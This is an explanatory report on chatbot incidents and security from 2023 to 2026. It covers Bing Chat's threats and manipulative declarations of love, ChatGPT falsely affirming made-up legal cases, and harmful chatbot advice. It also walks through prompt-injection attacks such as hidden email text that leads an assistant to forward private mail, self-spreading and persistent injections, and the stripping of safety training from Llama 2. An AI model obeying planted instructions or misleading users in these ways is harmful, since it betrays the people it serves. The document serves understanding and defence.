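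Microsoft responded with a post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*. It reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-written answers were positive, but that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or be "prompted/provoked" into an unintended tone. Microsoft explained that a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to match the user's tone. An essay in the AI Incident Database compares this tone matching to improvised comedy, where each actor accepts the partner's premise and builds on it. A program that continues text in the most likely way will do much the same with a gloomy or romantic premise.

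On Friday 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day (a turn is one question and one reply). Many users complained, and the company soon promised to bring longer chats back. It later raised the session limit to 30 turns. Meanwhile, it expanded the chatbot's audience, as O'Brien (2023) reported on 22 February in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*.

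Only some of this was adversarial prompting, and the worst publicity came from conversations in which nobody was trying to extract anything forbidden. Liu and von Hagen wrote text to make the model act against Microsoft's instructions, which caused Microsoft some embarrassment. The person who asked about a film was not attacking the model. Von Hagen's later question was also ordinary, although the chatbot's threat drew on material that his earlier attack had put on the web. Roose's case is harder to classify. He had invited the chatbot to explore its dark side, so its destructive fantasies were partly his doing, but he did not ask for the declarations of love and tried to change the subject.

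Microsoft wrote that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions, and that it was testing in the open to find them. A week earlier it had written that this work "can't be done solely in the lab". This is OpenAI's argument for early release, and the quick repair supports it. But a small internal test could have included long conversations. One tester could have held one in an afternoon. By Microsoft's figures, about 1% of chats ran to 50 messages or more, so a pilot of 1,000 conversations would have contained about ten of them.

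Microsoft may also have had a warning before the launch. Fortune (2023) found a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India said that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged that it had been testing a chat feature under that name in India since late 2020. If the complaint was genuine, the fault had appeared in real-world testing eleven weeks before the launch and nobody had acted on it.

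### Harm without an attacker

Four other cases of 2023 involved no attempt to get round a safeguard. They differ greatly in how much anyone has proved.

The best documented case is *Mata v. Avianca*, because a federal judge in New York made findings about it. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart injured his knee. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and the firm filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. After Avianca's lawyers could not find them, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it generated text saying that it was. In his opinion of 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that Schwartz and a colleague had acted in bad faith, and he imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for not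 checking the cases and for standing by them after the court had questioned them. The outcome fits poorly with the principle in *Stochastic Parrots* that builders should answer for their products' output, since OpenAI was not a party and paid nothing.

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. In May 2023 an activist, Sharon Maxwell, published replies in which Tessa had recommended counting calories and losing weight every week, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa down. It is less clear who was to blame. The researchers who designed Tessa had given it a fixed set of prewritten answers. NPR reported that Cass, the company that ran it, had since added generative AI, and the charity's leadership denied having approved such a change. No reporting identified anyone whom the advice had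 made ill. The case was also a labour dispute. The charity was closing its telephone helpline shortly after the staff had formed a union, and staff accused it of replacing them with a chatbot, which it denied.

The most serious case is also the least certain. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow showed the newspaper the conversations and said that without them he would still be alive. The Future of Life Institute cited the report in its FAQ and called the chatbot "a GPT clone". Chai had actually adapted an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so OpenAI's safeguards did not apply to it. The death and the conversations are well supported, but the claim that the chatbot caused the death rests on the widow's account, not a court's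 finding, and the man had already been severely anxious about climate change. The company behind the app told the magazine *Vice* that it had added a crisis message after hearing of the death.

Bloomberg reported on 2 May 2023 that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on its devices after discovering that staff had uploaded sensitive code to ChatGPT. Samsung feared that it could not retrieve or delete data held on another company's servers. Korean media had earlier described three incidents, including one in which an employee submitted a record of a meeting. The ban and Samsung's reason for it are established, but the details of the three incidents rest on press reports. There is no public evidence that a competitor saw the code.

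Stronger defences against jailbreaks would not have prevented any of these four incidents, and anyone who judged chatbot safety in 2023 only by whether users could break a chatbot's rules would have missed them all. Better training on how to answer vulnerable people might have helped with Tessa and the Chai chatbot. Mata's lawyers needed a model that did not make up sources, or a clear warning that theirs did. Samsung's staff needed a rule about what not to paste into a chatbot.

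### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, usually called the Garante, was the only body to get ChatGPT switched off in a country in 2023. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks.

The trigger was a software fault on 20 March 2023. ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and some could have seen subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. The Garante opened an inquiry and found wider problems, which it recounted in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024):

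- OpenAI had not properly informed users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data.
- It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models. The GDPR permits such use only on certain grounds, among them consent, a contract, and the company's legitimate interests.
- ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people, which made the personal data inaccurate.
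- OpenAI set a minimum age of 13 but did nothing to check it, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The English announcement, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), called this an "immediate temporary limitation". OpenAI then blocked Italian users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted, and offered to cooperate.

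The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, listed the conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy. OpenAI had until 30 April to publish a clear privacy notice and ask users their age. Its legal basis for training on users' data had to be consent or legitimate interests rather than a contract. It also had to let people object to the use of their data and have false statements about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have the data erased. The Garante also demanded a public information campaign by 15 May and a working age verification system by 30 September.

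OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first set of conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* lists a more visible privacy policy and a new form that let Europeans refuse the use of their data for training. OpenAI chose legitimate interests as its legal basis. People could email OpenAI or use an online form to ask it to correct false statements about them. Such corrections are difficult because a language model has no record of a person that somebody can simply edit, and OpenAI told the Garante that it was still researching how to handle them.

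The other conditions went less smoothly. For the campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought advertising space in two papers. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed the contents with it beforehand. For age checks, OpenAI chose a British company, Yoti, which could estimate age from a selfie with an error of 1.79 years. That is good for a photograph, but it would let some eleven-year-olds pass as thirteen.

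On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Irish authority should have had the case by then. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in one EU country normally deals with that country's authority on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, and twenty days later the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. Judge Damiana Colla followed an opinion of the European Data Protection Board and held that unfinished proceedings must move to the new lead authority, whatever the type of violation. The Garante's proceedings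 were unfinished because it had not yet reached a final decision.

She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) called the result a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, reported that no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The commentary nonetheless described the violations as hard to contest and the practical effect of the 2023 order as substantial.

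### What a six-month pause would have bought

A pause would not have prevented any of the harms just described, because they all came from models no stronger than GPT-4, which the institute was willing to leave in use. It also may not have stopped much training. Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company with the strongest model might have complied with little change to its plans.

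The pause could still have burdened some companies more than others. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that a limit set at GPT-4 would restrain OpenAI while its competitors trained their own models up to the same level. The institute had responded to a similar worry about other countries by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. But a competitor could gain from the delay without catching up, and several of the letter's signatories had ties to OpenAI's competitors.

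The institute mainly hoped that a pause would allow time to develop rules. A six-month pause starting on 28 March, the day the letter became public, would have ended in late September, before President Biden's October executive order and the December agreement on the EU's AI Act. The institute conceded in its FAQ that the policies on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but argued that a pause would help build the political will for them. Political will may have grown even without a pause.

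There is better evidence for slower release than for slower training. The forecasters OpenAI consulted before launching GPT-4 expected that a further delay and a quieter launch would ease the race between AI developers. A few more weeks of private trials could well have exposed Bing Chat's behaviour in long conversations. The Garante obtained a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age question in 29 days, using its legal power over a single product. These changes were modest, and the age question relied on users telling the truth, but no laboratory stopped training because of the letter.

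### The call returns in 2026

The heads of the laboratories acknowledged the danger. In May 2023, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The statement did not commit its signatories to any specific action.

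The Future of Life Institute dropped the fixed six-month term. In a statement dated September 2025, with 134,015 signatures, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that this would be safe and the public strongly supported it. This avoids the weakness of a fixed term, since the ban ends when those conditions are met, but it could also last forever.

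On 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other laboratories. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter and now ran a competing laboratory, posted his approval.

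The signatories had demanded independent review in 2023, quoting Altman's own essay in support. It is also the easiest of Amodei's steps for a company to take alone, because bringing in outside evaluators does not give competitors the lead. Slowing down would give them the lead unless they slowed down too, and evaluators could help there by letting each company check that its rivals were keeping to an agreement.

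Not all of the original letter's "key actors" supported a slowdown, even then. Mark Zuckerberg suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, the broadcaster ETV Bharat reported. The institute had expected governments to intervene if the companies could not agree. On 29 September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

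## Why security researchers warned against building on language models

Some security researchers warned the businesses that were connecting language models to inboxes, company files and payment systems, whereas the pause letter addressed the laboratories and its critics mostly wanted new laws. Anyone who could get text in front of a model could try to give it orders. GPT-3 already had this weakness in 2022, so the researchers' concern did not depend on models becoming more powerful.

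### One sequence of text

An application built on a language model typically handles a request like this:

1. It takes the system prompt that its builder wrote.
2. It adds the user's request.
3. If the task calls for outside information, it fetches a web page, a file or some emails and adds their text as well.
4. It sends everything to the model as one sequence of tokens.
5. The model produces a continuation. This may be an answer for the user, or a line in an agreed format that tells the application to use a tool, such as one that sends mail. The application then runs the tool.

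Call the system prompt s, the user's request u and the fetched text d. The model chooses each word w_t of its output using

p(w_t | s, u, d, w₁, …, w_{t−1}).

The builder wants the model to obey s first, follow u within the limits that s sets, and treat d as material to work on, not as instructions. But the formula has no term for authority, and everything to the right of the bar is text that affects the probabilities. Developers place markers between the parts and train models to give the system prompt more weight, but that priority, like a refusal, is only a tendency. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the same diagnosis for today's models, which still process instructions and untrusted data in one context.

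An ordinary email program does not have this problem. It can display a message containing instructions to delete every file without following them, because the code that displays messages never passes their text to the code that deletes files.

### What a hostile email can do

Suppose Anna has an assistant that reads her inbox and can send mail for her. A stranger sends her an email with white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward her recent bank correspondence to him. When Anna asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the application fetches the new messages, including the stranger's, and adds them to the model's input. The model may write only the summary, or it may also write a line that calls the sending tool. If it does, the application will run the call, because nothing in that line shows whose words led to it, and Anna will get her summary without noticing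 that her mail was forwarded.

How bad this is depends on what Anna has allowed the assistant to read and do.

| What the assistant can do | Worst likely result of the hostile message |
|---|---|
| Summarise one message that Anna pastes in | A false summary of that message |
| Read the whole inbox, with no way to contact anyone else | False summaries, or a message that the assistant leaves out |
| Read the inbox and send mail | Anna's private mail reaches the attacker, or strangers receive mail in her name |
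| Read the inbox, send mail and look up her contacts | The hostile message also spreads to her contacts, whose own assistants may read it |
| Read the inbox and make payments | Anna loses money |

Willison (2026) calls the combination that makes data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. If any one of these is missing, the attacker cannot steal Anna's mail, although he can still spoil her summary. An assistant that can open web addresses can send data out even without a mail tool. It can request an address that contains the stolen text, and whoever runs the server at that address can read the text in the server's records.

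### From a joke phrase to a measured weakness

In September 2022, Riley Goodside used text submitted for translation to make GPT-3 print a joke instead. He also tried the obvious fix of adding a warning to the builder's instruction that the text might contain tricks and that the model must keep translating, but GPT-3 still printed the joke. The next day he suggested a stricter format with the outside text in quotation marks, and another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, found an input that got past it.

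Other proposed fixes also failed. Some people suggested using a second model to detect attacks, but Marco Buono showed that the hostile text could include a message for that model too. OpenAI already sold a model with the separate fields for instructions and data that Willison had hoped for, but it was still vulnerable to instructions in the data field. Separating the fields does little if the model treats their contents the same way. Within a week of Goodside's first examples, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

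These were single examples. The first systematic figures came two months later from Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which won a best paper award at a machine-learning safety workshop. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, for tasks such as correcting grammar, and inserted short handwritten attacks where a user's text would go. A "goal hijacking" attack succeeded if GPT-3 printed a phrase the attacker had chosen instead of doing its task, and a "prompt leaking" attack succeeded if GPT-3 revealed the builder's instructions. On text-davinci-002, the newest GPT-3 model they tested, their main goal-hijacking attack succeeded 58.6% of the time and their best prompt-leaking attack 23.6%.

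Small changes to an attack greatly changed how often it worked. One wording of the leaking attack worked 2.9% of the time, and another worked eight times as often. Putting a row of ten separator characters between the application's text and the attack raised the hijacking rate from 43.6% to 58.6%. So a builder who sees one attack fail against his own product has learned very little about whether other versions would work.

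The newest model was the easiest to hijack. The same attack succeeded 13.8% of the time on the smallest version of GPT-3 and 30.5% on the predecessor of text-davinci-002. A model that is better at following instructions is probably also better at following an attacker's. However, five models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule, and one of the mid-sized models was less vulnerable than a smaller one. Success also varied with the content of the phrase. A harmless phrase got through 70% of the time and a call to kill all humans 49.3%, so any tendency GPT-3 had to avoid violent text gave the application only limited protection.

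Perez and Ribeiro studied attackers who type into the application themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, first published in February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues studied attackers who leave text where the model will find it, without ever using the application. They built mock assistants with tools to search the web, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes, then gave them prepared web pages and messages. The assistants ran on text-davinci-003 and, in a later version of the paper, on GPT-4.

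One mock assistant read a malicious email, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the email to them, which makes the email a kind of computer worm. Another saved the malicious instructions in its notes, behaved normally after a restart, and followed them again once the user asked it to read the notes. A third fetched new instructions from the attacker's server, which was also simulated, and began to answer like a pirate.

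Researchers also tested two commercial products. Bing Chat could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's browser, and it followed instructions on the page that were invisible to human visitors. In one session, it drew a user, played by a researcher, into small talk about his work, got his name and used it to make a link look personal. The hidden text had specified the goal but not the methods. Microsoft ended a Bing Chat session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page. GitHub Copilot, which suggests program code, also followed instructions planted in a code comment, though the effect was much weaker inside a large program.

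Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates because they found long conversations hard to score, and they put nothing on the public web that could reach a real victim. Their results show that such attacks were possible but don't establish how often they would work. However, they reported that their attacks often worked on the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show this.

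### HackAPrompt

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote about 600,000 attacks on language models, competing for $37,500 in prizes. OpenAI was among the sponsors.

Contestants faced ten challenges modelled on real applications, such as a translation bot. Each had a fixed instruction with a gap, and contestants could write only in the gap. They had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a secret key from its instructions. Both goals were harmless and a program could check them, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was dangerous. Contestants chose among three models: GPT-3, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, and FLAN-T5-XXL, an open-weight model from Google. The harder challenges filtered out certain words or altered the contestant's text before the model received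 it.

The score for a successful prompt was

score = m · d · (K − length in tokens),

where d is the difficulty of the challenge from 1 to 10, K is a large constant, and m is 2 for ChatGPT, which the organisers had found harder to attack, and 1 for the other two. The subtraction rewarded short prompts, because limiting the length of users' input was one of the defences people had proposed.

The organisers wrote the instructions using what they considered best practice and expected them to withstand attack. Contestants beat nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody beat the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution. In one challenge, the builder's instructions told the model not to disclose the key, but several teams extracted it with an input of two tokens.

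In the contest, 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts entered for a score worked, compared with 7.7% of the 560,161 tried in the practice area. The first rate is higher mostly because people could test a prompt before entering it. The second includes half-formed ideas and typing errors, and contestants made most of their practice attempts on a few of the harder challenges. Neither rate measures the chance that an attacker will break a given product. The more useful result for a builder is that a motivated crowd needed only days to find a way through every defence that plausibly had one.

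In the practice area, the rates for the three models were almost the same, at 7% or 8%, even though ChatGPT had the strongest reputation. Contestants chose their own mix of models and challenges, so these rates are not a fair comparison. Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that defences written into the prompt "*do not* work" and that having one model check another's output is not foolproof either. The contest measured only direct injection, because everyone typed directly into the application.

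### The warnings of August 2023

By then, businesses of every kind were adding language models to their products. On 1 August OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of common security flaws guide many software developers, published its first list for applications built on language models. Prompt injection, both direct and indirect, came first (OWASP, 2023). Nearly 500 specialists worked on the list, more than 130 of them as active contributors, according to Security Affairs. Developers could use the ranking to decide what to check first, though it reflected specialists' judgement rather than a count of attacks. Prompt injection is still first in the 2026 revision, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more freedom to act than its job requires, is third.

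Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, followed on 30 August with *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*. Its technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C, imagined a bank whose chatbot can answer questions about an account and move money. An attacker sends a customer a payment with hostile instructions in the reference line. When the customer later asks whether she is spending more this month, the chatbot reads through her transactions, and the planted instructions lead it to transfer her money to the attacker.

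He wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology" and that no certain remedy existed. He did not advise businesses against using language models, but said they should treat them like beta software, which a sensible bank would not allow to make transactions for customers. He also said businesses should design their systems so that they could tolerate the worst thing the model had permission to do.

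In August 2023 the warnings rested on demonstrations rather than recorded losses. David C's bank was hypothetical, and Greshake and colleagues attacked only mock-ups or their own browsers. David C did mention that developers had seen people attempt the attack on early products. A business could reasonably have replied that demonstrations did not show widespread crime, but the attacks needed no special skill, and the products that would make them profitable, assistants with access to mail and money, were only just arriving.

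### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Willison's comparison with SQL injection is useful up to a point. It helps people who have repaired a website after an SQL injection see why pasting a stranger's email into a prompt is unwise.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. The database parses the command before it processes the data, so if a user enters a command to delete a table as his name, the database treats that text as a name to store or look up. This works because databases already handle commands and values differently.

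In December 2025 the NCSC published a second article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C argued that a language model has no distinction between instructions and data to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. He had noticed that experienced web security staff assumed prompt injection was like SQL injection, and he called the comparison dangerous. People who expect a cure may wait for one, or buy a product that claims to be one. They may also block known attack phrases, which fails because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

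David C applied an older idea from computer security, the "confused deputy", to language models. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them, like an office manager who opens the archive for any caller who sounds official. Programmers can usually fix such a program by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C called language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot make that check reliably, and concluded that builders should limit what a confused model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

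His argument concerns current models and does not rule out a future design with a real boundary inside it. He wrote only that there was a good chance that prompt injection would never have a proper fix. But businesses are deploying the current models. He also pointed out that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. That happened even though a cure was available.

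### What developers can do about it

Developers of language models do not generally deny the problem, but they answer that people also fall for fraudulent emails, and companies still give their staff email accounts. Companies train their staff, limit what each person can do alone, and design procedures so that one mistake does not lose all the company's money. Each of these measures has a counterpart for language models.

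In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training a model to rank its sources of instructions. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks web pages and other material that a tool brings in. The model learns from examples in which these sources conflict, and the developer rewards it for following the higher-ranking text and ignoring contrary orders in the lower-ranking text. It must also learn to follow lower-ranking instructions that do not conflict, or it would become useless. The trained model resisted attacks better, including some types that were missing from its training, but the researchers expected that determined attackers could still get through.

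Microsoft found that injection is harder when builders clearly mark outside text as data. Such methods are useful because they lower the odds of an attack succeeding, but an attacker can send the same message to everyone who uses the same assistant. Every copy of a model has the same weak spots, whereas different tricks fool different human employees. As a hypothetical example, if training cut the chance of success per inbox from 50% to 1%, a message to 100,000 inboxes would still succeed about 1,000 times.

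Limits on a model's permissions hold even when the model follows an attacker's instructions, because ordinary software outside the model enforces them. David C recommended a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person has. Anna would not let a stranger send mail from her account, so an assistant reading a stranger's message should not be able to send mail from her account either.

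The rule is sound, but it makes assistants less useful. Much of the appeal of an email assistant is that it reads messages from strangers and acts on them. A common compromise is to let the assistant prepare an action and ask the user to approve it. This works as long as the user reads what she is approving, which she may no longer do after dozens of requests in a day.

In April 2023 Willison sketched a design that keeps outside text away from decisions by using two models. One can use tools but is never given untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, developed this into a fuller system called CaMeL in 2025. David C counts the CaMeL paper among the first major publications on preventing prompt injection by design.

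Suppose Anna asks her assistant to forward the plumber's latest invoice to her accountant. The first model sees only that request and writes a short program to find the plumber's latest message, extract the invoice, look up the accountant's address and send the invoice there. The second model reads the plumber's message and returns only the invoice. Ordinary software runs the program step by step and records where each value came from. Before it uses a tool, it checks the values against human-written rules, such as one that bars sending private files to an address taken from an incoming email. A hostile passage in the plumber's message cannot add a step, because the first model wrote the steps before the second model read the message.

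CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test jobs for AI assistants, with a guarantee that injected text could not change the plan. The same kind of assistant without the protection completed 84%. That is a small loss for a real guarantee, but the guarantee has limits. The plumber's message can still contain a false amount or account number, and the system will pass it on. Somebody also has to write the rules. And some requests can't be planned in advance. If Anna tells her assistant to do whatever her boss asks in an email, the steps depend on what the email says, so the system must either refuse or give up its protection.

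### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has become steadily more open about prompt injection as its products have gained the ability to act. In October 2025 it launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can click and type for the user. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI had said little at the launch about prompt injection, his biggest question about the product. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, then published a long statement describing prompt injection as an unsolved problem that adversaries would put serious effort into exploiting.

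In February 2026 OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode switches off or restricts the features through which stolen data could leave. For example, ChatGPT can still browse, but it sees only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so it sends no live request to a server that an attacker might control. OpenAI first offered the mode to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June.

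This removes one part of Willison's trifecta, the route for data to leave, and keeps the other two. OpenAI's help page, which Willison quoted with approval, says the mode does not keep hostile instructions out of the material ChatGPT reads, and that they can still affect the accuracy of its answers. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists agent mode, which lets ChatGPT carry out tasks by itself, and deep research, its tool for long investigations, among the features users lose. These are largely the abilities that made prompt injection dangerous. Customers with sensitive data who use the mode to turn them off are following advice the NCSC gave three years earlier, in 2023.

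OpenAI does not promise that the mode will prevent every theft. It warned that data could still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or newly discovered techniques. A flaw that the company repaired on 20 February, a week after the announcement, shows how easily such routes can be overlooked. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* reported that the security firm Check Point had found a way to extract data from ordinary ChatGPT conversations without the user's knowledge. The method combined prompt injection with the domain name system, the directory in which computers look up internet addresses. The name in a seemingly harmless lookup can contain data, and an attacker who runs the right part of the directory receives it.

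## The sceptics' case that jailbreaks add little danger, tested against the evidence

Unlike prompt injection, a jailbreak usually harms other people only if the user acts on the answer. Sceptics in 2023 doubted that many users would do this, or that the answer would help much if they did.

### The quantity in dispute

The dispute is about marginal risk, or what a jailbroken chatbot adds to the search engines, textbooks and other models a criminal already has. For one kind of crime, it is

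ΔR = N₁p₁C₁ − N₀p₀C₀,

where N is the number of people who try, p is each one's chance of success, and C is the average harm a success does. The subscript 1 marks a world with the jailbroken model, and 0 marks a world with every other tool but not that one. A screenshot of a chatbot giving a terrible answer is evidence about the first term only.

Serious crimes usually take several steps, and an attacker's chance of success, p, is roughly the product of his chances of getting through each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he has a 50% chance of finding the right information, 10% of getting the materials, 5% of making the weapon work and 20% of delivering it. His overall chance is one in 2,000. A chatbot that supplies perfect information raises it to one in 1,000. A sceptic would be right that the attack will still almost certainly fail, and someone worried about mass casualties would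 be right that it is now twice as likely to succeed. But if the chatbot also coaches him through the practical work and raises that 5% to 50%, his chance becomes one in 100. The added danger therefore depends heavily on which steps a chatbot can help with.

### Why the sceptics were unworried

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the sceptical case in their newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. When the pause letter warned in March 2023 that machines might flood the world with propaganda, they replied within days that the hard part of spreading false stories was getting them in front of people who would believe them, not writing them. Models good enough to do the writing had been freely available for some time, and they had seen no prominent campaign that used them.

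The same reasoning applies to more frightening requests. Much of what a jailbreak extracts is already on the web. Someone with instructions for making a weapon would also still have to buy controlled materials and handle them without having an accident or getting caught.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a model could identify misuse at all. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they gave the example of a phishing email. Its text can be identical to an honest marketing message, and the malicious part is the link or attachment, which the model may never see. They concluded that the best place to stop such attacks is where they arrive, for instance in email filters. They thought safety training did protect ordinary users from accidents like Bing Chat's, but was a poor defence against someone determined to do harm.

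*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Kapoor wrote with Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and others, proposed assessing marginal risk by identifying a threat, establishing the existing risk and defences, and then looking for evidence of what open models add. They found considerable marginal risk from image generators that produce fake sexual pictures of real people. For several other threats, they found too little research to judge the marginal risk, which does not show that it is low.

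### The open-release argument

Meta gave the sceptics another argument when it released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the model's parameters, and most businesses could use it for free. Meta said this would spread the benefits beyond the few companies able to train such models. It also said openness was safer, because developers and researchers could stress-test the models and help fix them. Meta also did its own red-teaming, and held back one of the four sizes it had trained because it had not had time to test it sufficiently.

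Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement in the same spirit on 31 October 2023, the day before a British government summit on AI safety. More than 70 people signed at first, including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu. They accepted that criminals could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. They thought it naive, and possibly dangerous, to believe that only tight proprietary control could protect society.

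Scrutiny helps most when developers can get the fix to users. A software project can release a corrected version, but anyone who wants the faulty Llama 2 can keep their copy. They can also remove its safety training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model with a single graphics processor and less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful test requests. A criminal with such a model has little reason to jailbreak ChatGPT.

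This argument is good as long as the open model is about as capable as the closed one, but in 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of Llama 2. The baseline also depends on how well companies protect their closed models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, ran the same attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two least secure and none in the two most secure.

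If an open release makes jailbreaking a rival's chatbot harmless, it does so by making the same help available to everybody. Each developer can then compare its new model with those already available and report that it adds almost no risk. If ten successive releases each raise the risk of some crime by a tenth, each increase looks negligible, but together they multiply the risk by 2.6. Developers have not agreed on a solution. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called this "baselining challenge" an open question.

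### Biology, from search times to a laboratory

The GPT-4 system card contained some early evidence on marginal risk. OpenAI's outside experts put the same questions about unconventional weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy, and was most likely to help people without scientific training. However, many of its answers were too vague to use, impractical or wrong in ways that could delay an attacker, and longer answers tended to contain more errors. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself to make such a weapon, though it could change what information people were able to find. This supports the sceptics' view that making a weapon takes more than information, but it contradicts their claim that a model adds little to what is already online, because that information can still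 be slow to find and hard to understand without training.

The few experts who timed their own searches were not running a controlled study, and a hackathon that autumn had the same weakness. Gopal and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people a version of Llama 2 with its safeguards removed and asked them to work out how to obtain a dangerous virus. Some got nearly all the key information. But no comparison group tried the same task with only the internet, so nobody could say how much of that success was due to Llama 2.

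Two studies in January 2024 made this comparison. In a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams plan a biological attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had the internet and a language model, and others had only the internet. Experts graded how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

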